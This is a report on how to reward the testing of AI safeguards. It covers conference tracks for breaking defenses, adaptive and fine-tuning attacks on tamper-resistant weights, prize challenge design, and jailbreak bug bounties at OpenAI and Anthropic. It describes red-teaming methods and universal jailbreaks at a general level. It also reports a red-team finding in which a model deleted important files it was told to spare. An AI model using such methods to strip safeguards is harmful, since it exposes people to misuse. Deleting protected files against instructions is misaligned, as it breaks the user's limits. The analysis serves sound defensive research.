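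The high bar also does little for defense authors who sink their own work. In the invented example of the previous section, an honest failure needed the same 25% chance of publication as an apparent success. If the real chance were 10%, thorough testing would be worth

5% + 0.8 × 10% = 13%

which is about half of what weak testing earns.

The reproducibility track grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which began in 2018 by inviting researchers to repeat published results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, which announced the track, acknowledges that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward such studies, and promises to value failures to reproduce as highly as confirmations. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study of TAR would qualify because TAR appeared at a 2025 conference, but a study of a defense from 2023 would not. Strictly repeating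 TAR's experiments would have confirmed its results, so the breaker would have to present the work as a test of how far the claim generalizes, which the call allows.

TMLR already gives some credit for re-examining defenses. In May 2026, it gave five researchers a reproducibility certification for a paper revisiting a published defense against malicious AI editing of people's faces (TMLR, 2026).

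The NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets track is probably the best place to submit a break. NeurIPS explicitly invites audits, stress tests and negative results there, and a break is in effect an audit of the tests that support a defense paper's claim. NeurIPS also tells the track's reviewers that exposing failure modes can count as originality, which is more favorable to breaks than the main track's demand for surprise. But the criticized authors have no special role, and no rule would link an accepted audit to the paper it criticizes. NeurIPS scheduled the first decisions under these rules for late September 2026, so it is too early to judge how breaks fare.

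Software engineering is further along in publishing negative results. ISSRE, a conference on software reliability, opened a track for replications and negative results in 2026. According to its *Call for Papers*, earlier tracks of this kind had been very well received. Authors with a working solution may use the track to write up their failed attempts. Under a similar rule, researchers who develop a defense for an AI model could get credit for the versions that failed as well as the one that worked.

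### Requiring an adaptive attack

Conferences could also try to keep out weak defenses by requiring every defense paper to include an adaptive attack. The best evidence on what this would achieve comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind Carlini's account of thirteen broken defenses. It reports that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defenses, although researchers were already doing what the rule would require.

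A common mistake was to test a new defense with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this proves little because, as their informal theorem states, someone can build a weak defense that stops any given attack. They suspect that attack papers encouraged this mistake by showing only the final successful attack, and not how its authors found it or what they tried first. Their own paper therefore describes the whole process for each defense, from first reading to final result.

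Even careful authors can get this wrong. One of the thirteen teams seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected its defense to survive. But the team had designed its adaptive attack around a slightly wrong objective, and much of the attack's effort was wasted. An attack with a better objective cut the accuracy of one version of the defense from 30% to 11%, and of another from 55% to 37%. The second version still gave some protection, though less than an older standard method.

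Defenders would need more time and computing power to follow the rule. Each attempt to break a tamper-resistant safeguard is a fine-tuning run, and a thorough test needs many. Reviewers would have to judge the quality of the attack, which is much harder than checking that the paper includes one.

A shared test suite such as *TamperBench* can set a minimum standard that reviewers can check quickly. Tramèr and colleagues would accept this only as a sanity check. The leading automated attack of the time had covered four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and it only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely by hand. They concluded that no automated tool could test defenses adequately. But they were writing about fixed programs, and coding agents that can read a defense's code and write a new attack for it may change that conclusion.

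### Releasing code and weights

A breaker who has the defenders' code can find mistakes that the paper doesn't reveal. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one paper reported success rates of 8.5% and 32% for two versions of an attack on its defense, when the two normally differ by a few points. They found in the code that the defenders had left out a step of the standard method, both in their attack and in the defense itself. A corrected and simpler attack then reduced the defense's accuracy to zero on one set of images and below 1% on another. All thirteen defense teams had published their code or supplied it on request. Defenders are not always this cooperative, and Carlini's emails about the IEEE S&P defense went unanswered for six weeks.

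The weights matter at least as much for tamper resistance. Without them, a breaker has to retrain the defended model, and the defenders can blame any failure on bad settings in that retraining. Hossain and colleagues found that such complaints are sometimes fair. Publishing the weights also ensures that everyone tests the same model, so the defenders can't answer a break by describing a component that nobody else has seen.

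The rules for the Evaluations & Datasets track offer a partial template for defense papers. Authors must provide code at submission if their main contribution is a tool that others will run, and every accepted paper must make its code and data public by the final version. The rules do not require trained weights, but a conference could require them for defense papers at submission so that reviewers can use them.

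Academic defenders would lose little from this because they usually start from a model that is already public. A company might refuse to publish a model it had planned to sell. It would then have to publish its defense elsewhere or demonstrate it on an open model. Reviewers would need computing power for even a brief check. They would also need to be careful with submitted code. NeurIPS warns its reviewers that nobody has vetted the code for security flaws and recommends running it on an isolated machine.

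### Inviting a breaker as coauthor

Defenders could bring in an outside breaker before they submit a paper. They would give the breaker the weights, the threat model, and a fixed amount of time and computing power, and list the breaker as a co-author. For open-weight models, the main advantage is that the defenders can still fix flaws before they release the weights.

Nobody seems to have tried shared authorship between defenders and breakers as a conference rule, so the case for it rests on argument. Adding a breaker brings in skill, but if reviewers accept only defenses that appear to work, the breaker gets a publication only by failing to break the defense. The breaker then has the same reason as the defender to stop testing early.

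The breaker would have to receive credit whatever the test finds. A conference could accept the test plan before anyone runs the test and publish the outcome either way. Alternatively, the breaker could write a signed report with separate conclusions, which the conference would publish even if the defenders withdrew their paper. Under either arrangement, defenders would lose some control and could no longer quietly drop a defense that fails.

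Requiring every defense paper to have an attacker as a coauthor would also leave fewer qualified reviewers. Coauthors can't review their own paper, and the people best able to attack defenses are the ones conferences most need as reviewers. Each big conference receives so many defenses that a universal requirement looks unrealistic. It would make more sense to require this only for the few safeguards that a developer plans to ship.

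### When a short note is enough

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses without any new technique, and wrote that the tools to test them properly already existed. Their paper is valuable because it explains why competent people kept getting the tests wrong. They sorted the failures into recurring themes, such as attacks that pursue the wrong goal, and drew lessons from each case that apply to future defenses. Rosati and colleagues' proof about methods that slow fine-tuning is more general, since it covers future defenses of the same class.

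But researchers who aim for general lessons leave out some cases. When two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, Tramèr and colleagues picked only one. This was sensible for a paper about method, but a developer considering the other defense would find no warning about it there.

A short note would be enough for such cases. It needs to state the original claim and its threat model, show that the attack stays within that threat model and leaves the model useful, and give the results of several runs. Someone other than the breaker should then repeat the attack. Qi and colleagues' finding about repeated runs of TAR's original attacks would fit on a page. Checking it might take few resources, if Casper and colleagues are right about what such attacks need.

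Defenders can help check a refutation. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to all thirteen teams before submitting their paper and offered them code or examples. Twelve teams replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. A note hardly needs reviewers if the defenders agree with it, but it does need them if the two sides disagree about the threat model, and then a page is probably too short.

A note won't help a career much, since hiring committees tend to count papers, but it would give the breaker a dated, citable result for a few days' work. Someone with a dozen notes may have enough material for a general paper. ICLR is unlikely to suit notes, because it asks for "slow science" in its 2027 call and warns that a typical paper takes far more work than a course project. It also keeps rejected submissions public under their authors' names, which may deter a student from challenging a well-known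 group.

### Linking a defense to its breaks

A critique published as a paper or a note doesn't help readers who never find it. Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to link each accepted critique directly to the paper it criticizes, as journals do with corrections. Of these measures, linking takes the least work for reviewers, who will already have judged the critique, and it works whether or not other papers cite the critique.

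Links can harm the defenders, because a link can stay up when the problem no longer exists. The defenders may have released a better version, or the critic may have made a mistake, as with Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The page would need to allow replies and corrections, and each link should be labelled to show whether the attack stayed inside the claimed threat model. Kuo and colleagues' attack on TAR, for example, fell outside it, but a developer would still want to know about the attack.

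Volunteers have started to build records of this kind. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* describes an effort in July and August 2026 in which participants used coding agents to try to reproduce individual claims from conference papers, then published logs of what worked and what failed. An automated judge checked the logs, and the first 750 people to sign up and ask could get $20 of computing credit each. Attempts this cheap could cover far more defenses than human breakers will. For safeguards, the judge would also have to recognize when an attack failed only because it was weak, which experienced human reviewers have often missed.

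The most important warnings may belong on a model's download page, on a platform such as Hugging Face, rather than on a conference page. A developer choosing a protected model is more likely to see the download page, so a link there would probably reach more of the people who rely on the safeguard.

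## Prize challenges: rules, payouts and what an unclaimed prize shows

A prize challenge offers cash for a break, whereas academic credit arrives months after the work, if at all. The sponsor names a target, sets the rules and a closing date, and pays the people who break the target. Cryptographers were running such contests in the 1980s, and since 2023 several have targeted language models. The closest precedent for a challenge on released weights is one that OpenAI ran on one of its open-weight models in August 2025, although its rules excluded the attacks that tamper-resistant safeguards are designed to stop.

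### OpenAI's $500,000 challenge

OpenAI announced the challenge on the day it released the gpt-oss models, offering a $500,000 prize fund for finding new safety problems (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). The target was gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models, which runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Entrants had three weeks. Each team could submit up to five findings, according to a copy of the rules, *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025). Teams could inspect the weights but could not retrain or alter the model. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by one of the teams, assumes the same limit. The strongest attacker it considers runs the model on his own machine but "cannot change the weights of the model".

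The rules don't explain the exclusion, but two reasons seem plausible. Fine-tuning was already well known to remove ordinary refusals, and the judges gave duplicates of known weaknesses zero for novelty. OpenAI had also never claimed that gpt-oss would resist tampering.

In OpenAI's gpt-oss red-teaming challenge, seven judges, three of them from OpenAI, scored each finding on severity, number of people affected, novelty, reproducibility and method. Ten winners were each to receive $50,000. More than 5,900 people took part and over 600 entries were submitted, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a German research center about its own team's result. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, announced that it was one of the ten winners. The other nine are harder to identify. According to an entrant's account, ndurner's *Safety evaluation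 competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, fifteen teams presented at the closing workshop, including both winners and honorable mentions.

One of those teams got the model to treat invented policy text in a user's request as its own reasoning, and the weakness also appeared in a hosted OpenAI model. Lin and colleagues found that when they asked the model to delete 90% of a set of files but spare the important ones, it usually deleted important files too. It stopped doing this when they asked it to delete "most" of the files.

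These are useful findings about the model as OpenAI shipped it, but they don't show what happens once someone changes the weights. OpenAI also promised a report and a public dataset of the confirmed findings, but it is unclear whether it has published either.

### Setting the rules for a challenge on weights

Other contests also leave out attacks on model weights. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a spring 2025 challenge, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, that paid entrants from a $171,800 pool for breaking AI agents. Entrants reached the agents through a website and had no access to the weights. A challenge on defended weights would have to combine rules from existing contests with new ones.

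The organizer would start by releasing the defended weights, the code that produced them, the exact claim with its threat model, and an undefended copy of the model for comparison. The defended model should first have to pass a usefulness test, as in a 2024 contest in which teams protected a secret held by a language model. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) explains that a defense refusing every request "would be impenetrable, but would fail our utility evaluation".

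A usefulness test would probably have kept TAR out. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, score a model at regular points during a fine-tuning attack by multiplying two numbers:

safety × capability

Safety is the share of biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. A model that does badly on either gets a low score. Over a whole attack, TAR came last of eleven models, at about 0.15, against 0.32 for an undefended model of the same size and family. TAR got only about 8% of the biosecurity questions right, when guessing would get about 25%, which suggests it often failed to give a valid answer.

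The organizer then has to set a computing budget. "Hundreds of steps" is too vague to enforce, so the rules should state a total amount of computing on named hardware, and whether that total covers only the final attack or also the search for it. Counting the search measures how much computing the first attacker needs, but everyone else needs only enough for the final attack once he has shared his method.

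Entrants could submit either their modified weights or a script that judges can rerun. Modified weights are easy to test, but they reveal little about how the entrant made them. If the defenders started from a public model such as Llama 3, an entrant could submit the original with a few weights changed and claim to have removed the safeguard. The entrant could also far exceed the permitted budget without the judges knowing.

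A script solves both problems if the judges run it themselves, starting from the released weights, on a metered machine with no internet connection. They also need to limit the size of the files that come with it, or an entrant could hide the original weights inside. But at $50 per run, running the scripts from 100 entries ten times each would cost $50,000, which may be as much as the prize. It would be cheaper to ask for both the weights and the script, test the weights first, and rerun the script only if the weights pass.

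To pass, the weights must show that the harmful ability came back. The undefended copy gives a natural scale:

share recovered = (attacked − defended) / (undefended − defended)

TAR's reported biosecurity scores are 70.5% for the undefended model and 28.1% for the defended one, so an attack that raises the defended model's score to 60% recovers 31.9 of the 42.4 points, or about 75%. The rules could count recovery above, say, 70% as a break, provided the model loses no more than a tenth of its general ability, the limit Hossain and colleagues used. The organizer has to say in advance which model's ability that tenth is measured against. If it is the undefended model's, a defense that damages the model also makes the prize harder to win.

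An organizer can also set a threshold that nobody can reach. In a 2023 contest with $37,500 in prizes, one task allowed entrants to write only in emojis. No one solved it, and *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) says it may have no solution. A tampering challenge would have the same flaw if it required a higher harmful score than the undefended model gets. The sponsor could then advertise that nobody had won.

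Judges need to run each attack several times because fine-tuning attacks depend partly on luck. A rule that an attack must succeed every time would have disqualified the attacks on TAR by Qi and colleagues, who kept the best of several runs, even though a real attacker needs only one success. The fairer rule is to count the steps used in failed runs as well. If a 500-step attack works one time in five, an attacker needs five runs on average, or about 2,500 steps. Ten reruns of such an attack would have an 89% chance of producing at least one success, and would also give the judges a rough idea of the success rate.

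Test scores also vary by chance. A model with a true accuracy of 55% will get 60 or more right on a test of 100 questions about 18% of the time. Someone who enters ten such models, each tested on different questions, has an 87% chance that at least one will reach a threshold of 60.

Several other loose rules would let someone win without earning it:

| Loose rule | How someone can exploit it | Tighter rule |
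|---|---|---|
| The budget limits steps only | Put far more examples into each step | Limit total computing |
| Entrants may use any data | Train the model on the test answers | Keep the questions secret and supply the data |
| Entries are unlimited | Resubmit near misses until one passes by luck | Allow few entries and use new questions for the final check |
| The sponsor pays per break | Claim one weakness many times with small changes | Pay once per weakness |
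| The defense's authors judge | Rule awkward attacks out of scope | Use judges with no stake in the result |

After the judges confirm a break, the organizer pays and publishes the results. The results should include failed entries and the time and computing they took, because otherwise nobody can tell how hard people tried. Winners also need permission to publish something, since they would lose academic credit under a confidentiality agreement. A later section discusses how much of the attack they should describe.

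### When it is worth entering

A researcher has to decide whether to enter before knowing whether the attack will work. Let p be the chance of winning, B the prize, R the value of the reputation that comes with a win, and C the cost of trying. Entering is worth it if

p(B + R) > C

Suppose the attempt costs $12,000, mostly in the researcher's time, and has a 30% chance of winning. Then the prize and the reputation together must be worth more than

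$12,000 / 0.3 = $40,000

If the researcher values the reputation at $15,000, the prize has to be over $25,000. This assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing and that the researcher doesn't mind the risk. A student who can't afford to lose the $12,000 would want better odds or a larger prize.

In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calculated that a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work by a competent analyst at $125 an hour, which isn't enough time to get through the code. He thought $100,000 might be worth a look and $1 million would start to be interesting. He also warned that an entrant may lose to someone faster, or that the company may refuse to pay. A sponsor can address the risk of nonpayment by depositing the money with a third party before the contest opens.

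The costs Schneier described were high partly because many companies kept their designs secret, so entrants had to work out how a product worked before attacking it. A challenge that releases the weights and training code removes that work, so smaller prizes might be enough.

Competition pushes the required prize up again. Suppose three equally good teams each have a 30% chance of finding a break, independently of one another, and only the first to succeed gets the money and the credit. Each team's chance of winning is then

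(1 − 0.7³) / 3 ≈ 22%

and the prize and reputation have to be worth about $55,000. With ten teams, the figure is about $123,000. A sponsor who advertises widely may therefore put off the specialists it most needs. Paying for several different breaks would help, as OpenAI did with its ten equal prizes.

Even so, the odds in OpenAI's contest were poor. With ten prizes for about 600 entries, the average entry had a one-in-sixty chance of winning $50,000, which made it worth about $830. That would pay for less than seven hours of work at Schneier's 1998 rate. Strong teams had better odds, but the money alone can't explain why so many people entered. Schneier thought the few good contests worked because researchers already found the problem interesting and the contest drew attention to it. His main example was a series of prizes from the company RSA for factoring large numbers.

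Researchers also have less reason to attack a defense with a good reputation. The 30% in the example could be an 80% chance that the defense has a flaw, times a 37.5% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. If researchers come to think the chance of a flaw is only 40%, p falls to 15% and the required total doubles to $80,000. A fixed prize will therefore attract the fewest attackers to the defenses people are most likely to trust.

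The sponsor can avoid some of this by paying for effort. If it pays selected teams a fee F whatever they find, the condition becomes

F + p(B + R) > C

If the sponsor pays each team a $6,000 fee, the prize and reputation in the first example need to be worth only $20,000. Fees for ten teams would cost $60,000 before anyone had found anything, but the sponsor would know that ten competent teams had tried. Schneier's own company instead offered $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, its encryption method, whether or not anybody broke it.

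### What an unclaimed prize shows

Companies that run cracking contests often argue that if nobody wins, the product must be secure. Schneier attacked this argument in his article. He pointed to FEAL, an encryption method from the 1980s, whose designers published a coded message and offered a prize for reading it. Nobody won, although FEAL was badly flawed and cryptographers later broke it in several ways. Entrants had only the coded message to work with, which is less than cryptographers normally assume an attacker has. Similarly, an unclaimed prize in OpenAI's contest would have been no evidence of tamper resistance, because the rules excluded tampering.

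With better rules, an unclaimed prize is some evidence. How much depends mainly on d, the chance that the contest would catch a bad defense. Suppose that, before the contest, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the defense holds within its threat model. A defense that holds always survives, assuming the judges make no mistakes. A bad one survives with probability 1 − d. After an unclaimed prize, the chance that the defense holds is

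0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − d))

| Chance of catching a bad defense | Belief that the defense holds, after survival |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 98.7% | 95% |

If a contest catches half of all bad defenses and the prize goes unclaimed, an observer will still think the defense is probably bad. Even if the contest catches nine in ten, more than a quarter of the doubt remains. A successful break is much stronger evidence, because one confirmed attack within the threat model proves that the defense is bad.

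If a defense has a 20% chance of being sound, surviving two independent contests that each catch half of all bad defenses would raise that chance to 50%. But if the same people try the same ideas in both, the second contest adds almost nothing. Schneier made this point about entrants within a single contest. Ten people who each work 100 hours may all have tried the same things, and some may not have been competent.

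Large numbers of participants are weak evidence of a thorough test. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that a security contest in September 2025 drew 504 registrants, of whom 217 solved at least one of its eleven tasks and 74 solved the last one. Those tasks involved tricking chatbots, and fewer people know how to attack a model's weights. Lack of time can also leave a test incomplete. Lin and colleagues left one result blank in their gpt-oss paper because they had run out of time, and listed two further observations they had not been able to explore.

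Some successful entrants may also keep quiet. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply to Schneier on the cypherpunks mailing list, argued that a successful entrant could often earn far more by waiting for the product to ship and then using the flaw. With a released model, the entrant does not need to wait. Suppose entrants would find flaws in 90% of bad defenses, but one successful entrant in five stayed silent and nobody else found the flaw. Then d would fall to 72%, and the observer's belief after an unclaimed prize would be 47% instead of 71%.

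### SIKE: 408 days unclaimed

A well-run contest on SIKE, an encryption method, shows how long a serious flaw can go unnoticed. The designers of SIKE meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it was a candidate for an official standard. On June 9, 2021, Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) offered $5,000 and $50,000 for solving two deliberately weak versions. Costello (2021), a Microsoft researcher, presented the challenge in a paper defending SIKE and urged supporters of other methods to set up similar challenges.

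Entrants had to describe their method and the computing they had used. Their answer also had to match a published digital fingerprint, so no judge needed to decide whether it was good enough. Tests of a safeguard can't be this clear-cut, because harmful ability comes in degrees.

Two researchers claimed the smaller prize after 80 days. The larger one went unclaimed for 408 days, until Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru won it in July 2022 with a new mathematical attack. The attack took about four minutes on the smaller version and six on the larger, according to Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU*. It also worked on SIKE itself. Tom's Hardware's *Single-Core PC Breaks Post-Quantum Encryption Candidate Algorithm in One Hour* quotes one of SIKE's inventors, who called the approach "really unexpected". Microsoft Research's *Supersingular Isogeny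 Key Encapsulation (SIKE)* (2018), the project's page, now warns that SIKE is insecure and nobody should use it.

For over a year, people who trusted SIKE could point out that nobody had won the $50,000 prize for breaking even a weakened version, and that someone had claimed the smaller prize, so capable people were clearly looking. Both points were true, but the flaw was there the whole time. The contest was probably quite good at catching familiar kinds of weakness and poor at catching one that nobody had thought of. Surviving such a contest should therefore raise confidence mostly in a system's resistance to known types of attack.

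SIKE supports Schneier's argument less clearly than it seems to. He wanted people to rely on years of expert analysis instead of contests, but the idea behind SIKE was ten years old when Microsoft offered the prizes, and a decade of analysis had also missed the flaw. It is also hard to know whether the money helped, since Castryck and Decru got a famous result from their attack and might well have done the work unpaid.

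The sponsor of a safeguard challenge could copy the graded targets by offering a small prize for a break that uses a large budget and bigger prizes for breaks that use less. The claimed prizes would then show roughly how large a budget it takes to remove the safeguard, which is more informative than a single verdict.

### Paying a defense for surviving

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) described a contest planned by researchers at Google and elsewhere. Defenders would build a model that could tell birds from bicycles. The model could abstain when it was unsure, but a single confident mistake would break it. The first team to break a defense would get a small prize, and the first defense to last 90 days would win the main prize, which Citi Newsroom put at a quarter of the fund.

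The rules were good in several respects. Attackers could submit any image, including photographs, drawings and 3D renderings, as long as people could easily tell what it was. According to Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a break would count only if human labelers agreed unanimously about the image. Defenders couldn't win by abstaining every time, because a model also had to label 80% of a hidden set of ordinary images correctly.

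The prizes were less well designed. SIKE's larger prize went unclaimed for more than 360 days, so a flawed defense could easily have lasted 90 days and won. Small attacker prizes made this more likely, since they gave skilled people little reason to enter. They also gave attackers and defenders a reason to collude. If a break paid the attacker $5,000 and survival paid the defender $50,000, an attacker who found a flaw on day 80 could offer to keep quiet for $20,000, and both would gain. The sponsor could prevent this by offering a single sum, to go to whoever breaks the defense within 90 days or, if nobody does, to the defender. Hiding a break would then leave the two sides no extra money to share.

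Nobody seems to have tested these rules with real money. The organizers began with an unpaid warm-up against fixed attacks. According to a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, in April 2020 they were still checking a claimed solution to the warm-up and preparing to launch the full contest. It is not clear whether the contest ever opened.

### Raising the prize until someone claims it

A sponsor who doesn't know how much to offer for a break can start with a small prize and raise it. Gray Swan AI's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Arena* (2024) used a simple version of this in a contest where entrants tried to prompt 25 models into answering harmful requests. The first person to break each model would get $1,000 if it was among the first 20 broken, and $2,000 if it was among the last five.

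A prize for breaking a safeguard could rise every month until someone claims it or the money runs out. Some researchers might find a break early and wait for the prize to grow, but they would risk someone else claiming it first. The amount claimed would give a rough idea of what a break costs.

If the prize reaches $100,000 and nobody enters, the entry condition gives an estimate too. A researcher who puts the chance of winning at 30% and values the reputation at $15,000 would enter if the work cost less than

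0.3 × ($100,000 + $15,000) = $34,500

So either no such researcher knew about the contest, or those who did expected the work to cost more than that. This is an estimate by people who haven't tried, and a criminal group or a government might spend more. But it at least describes the safeguard in terms of cost. A developer could also keep such an offer open for as long as people use the model, which would make it more like a bug bounty.

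## Bug bounties for hosted models and what they would buy for released weights

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report flaws. Software companies have long run them, and OpenAI and Anthropic now run them for safeguards on models they host. The usual target is a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful questions. Private reporting gives the developer time to fix the flaw before anyone misuses it. Nobody can fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a bounty on released weights would have to serve a different purpose.

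### From application to payment

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000, on a sliding scale, for each new universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that gets detailed answers across a set of harmful biology questions. Researchers apply through a form, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and join through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms. They receive the questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model, with the same protective filters that customers face. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to judge how detailed and accurate the answers are, and its decision is final.

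OpenAI has a similar program, which it made permanent in July 2026, doubling the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The previous version, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, required a single prompt that would get answers to five biology questions without setting off the moderation system. Only the first person to succeed would receive the full reward.

Anthropic's maximum has also risen, from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and then to $35,000. Higher rewards could mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find or that developers have more to lose from them. OpenAI still offers much more for the worst flaws in its general bug bounty, where the top payout rose to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

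Anthropic also has a newer channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe it as unpaid but open to anyone, with no NDA. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so both would benefit from the better channels they ask for.

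| Program | Top reward | What researchers may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | No prompts, answers or findings without consent |
| Anthropic, biology | $35,000 | That the program exists and that they took part; the rest needs consent |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Nothing | Their findings, after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic |

### Anthropic's public test in 2025

Anthropic's biology bounty tests its constitutional classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave out this kind of protection.

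The first bounty on these classifiers lasted two months and offered up to $15,000. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. The 2025 research paper of the same name gives a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

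In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The 339 participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. They spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Two days after the start, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

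Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It awarded both prizes and also paid the other two participants, for a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of testing. Anthropic published the winners' names and the general kinds of attack that had worked, so a developer can evidently run such a test without keeping everything secret.

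The classifiers failed this test, though the conditions helped the attackers. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have updated them and investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. It's hard to say whether the classifiers failed because the crowd was larger, since the two groups attacked different versions with different questions.

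### What the reports buy for a hosted model

Reports from later paid testing helped Anthropic redesign the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design over 695,000 queries. Four were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. Some attacks worked because one filter checked the model's answers without the requests. Anthropic replaced the separate filters with one that checks requests and answers together, and testers then found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries.

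Testers found weaknesses at about half the old rate, but at the old rate they would have found only about four in 226,000 queries, so finding two could be luck. The evidence for a cheaper version of the new design is stronger. Testers found five weaknesses in 569,000 queries, when at the old rate they would have found about eleven. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak of that version, but experts outside the program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools, so the program's result made the safeguard look stronger than it was.

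The developer of a hosted model can also respond to a single report within weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to point out software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. By the end of the month, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government had lifted the controls. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

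Anthropic maintains that the report revealed nothing dangerous, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, though the company is assessing a flaw in its own product. Anthropic still lost almost three weeks of sales of a new model because of the report, which gives any developer a reason to fear reports. It could also address the problem by retraining a classifier, an option the developer of a downloaded model would not have had.

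### Secrecy and its price

The main reason for secrecy is that a published jailbreak could help criminals before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this reason but object that the NDAs have no end date and cover much more than they need to. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed, although it is allowed to publish whatever they submit.

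A fixed jailbreak can still be dangerous if it works on another company's model. But that is a reason to warn the other company, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the NDAs leave it unclear whether participants may do so. Anthropic is more open about ordinary security flaws. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the company asks researchers to report a shared flaw to every affected AI company. The terms of its security bounty also support publication once both sides agree on the timing.

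Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the cyber channel is more open because Anthropic was under pressure to show a credible process after the export controls. Another possible reason is that a detailed answer about a biological weapon stays dangerous after the developer fixes the jailbreak, while a software vulnerability loses most of its value once people install the patch. This would justify keeping the answers secret, but not hiding the fact that someone broke the safeguard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division, in which researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

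Secrecy also makes a bounty more expensive. In the previous section's example, a researcher who valued the reputation from a win at $15,000 would enter for a prize of about $25,000. If an NDA cuts that value to $2,000, the prize has to be $38,000, which is more than Anthropic's maximum. Some researchers may refuse to sign one at any price. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News commenter who was interested in OpenAI's program but thought that an NDA was "a lot to ask".

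Developers would find it harder to get researchers to sign an NDA for released weights, because they can offer little except money in return. The developer of a hosted model can also offer free access and permission to test. Anyone who has downloaded a model already has access, and often has permission too, since licenses like that of gpt-oss allow users to modify the model. Researchers who test their own copy also have no account to lose and don't use the developer's computers.

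### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) accept some reports of ordinary security flaws, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they exclude jailbreaks. Google says it excludes them because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they found no way to describe a technique and got no acknowledgment. They also dispute Google's reason, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

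They seem to be right about hosted models, given how quickly Anthropic blocked the technique in the Amazon report. But Google's reason is much stronger for released weights. A few examples of a fine-tuning attack might help a developer train its next model, but they don't change the copies already in use.

Even a developer that invites reports may not answer them. SpaceXAI tells people to email its safety team about problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the team a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

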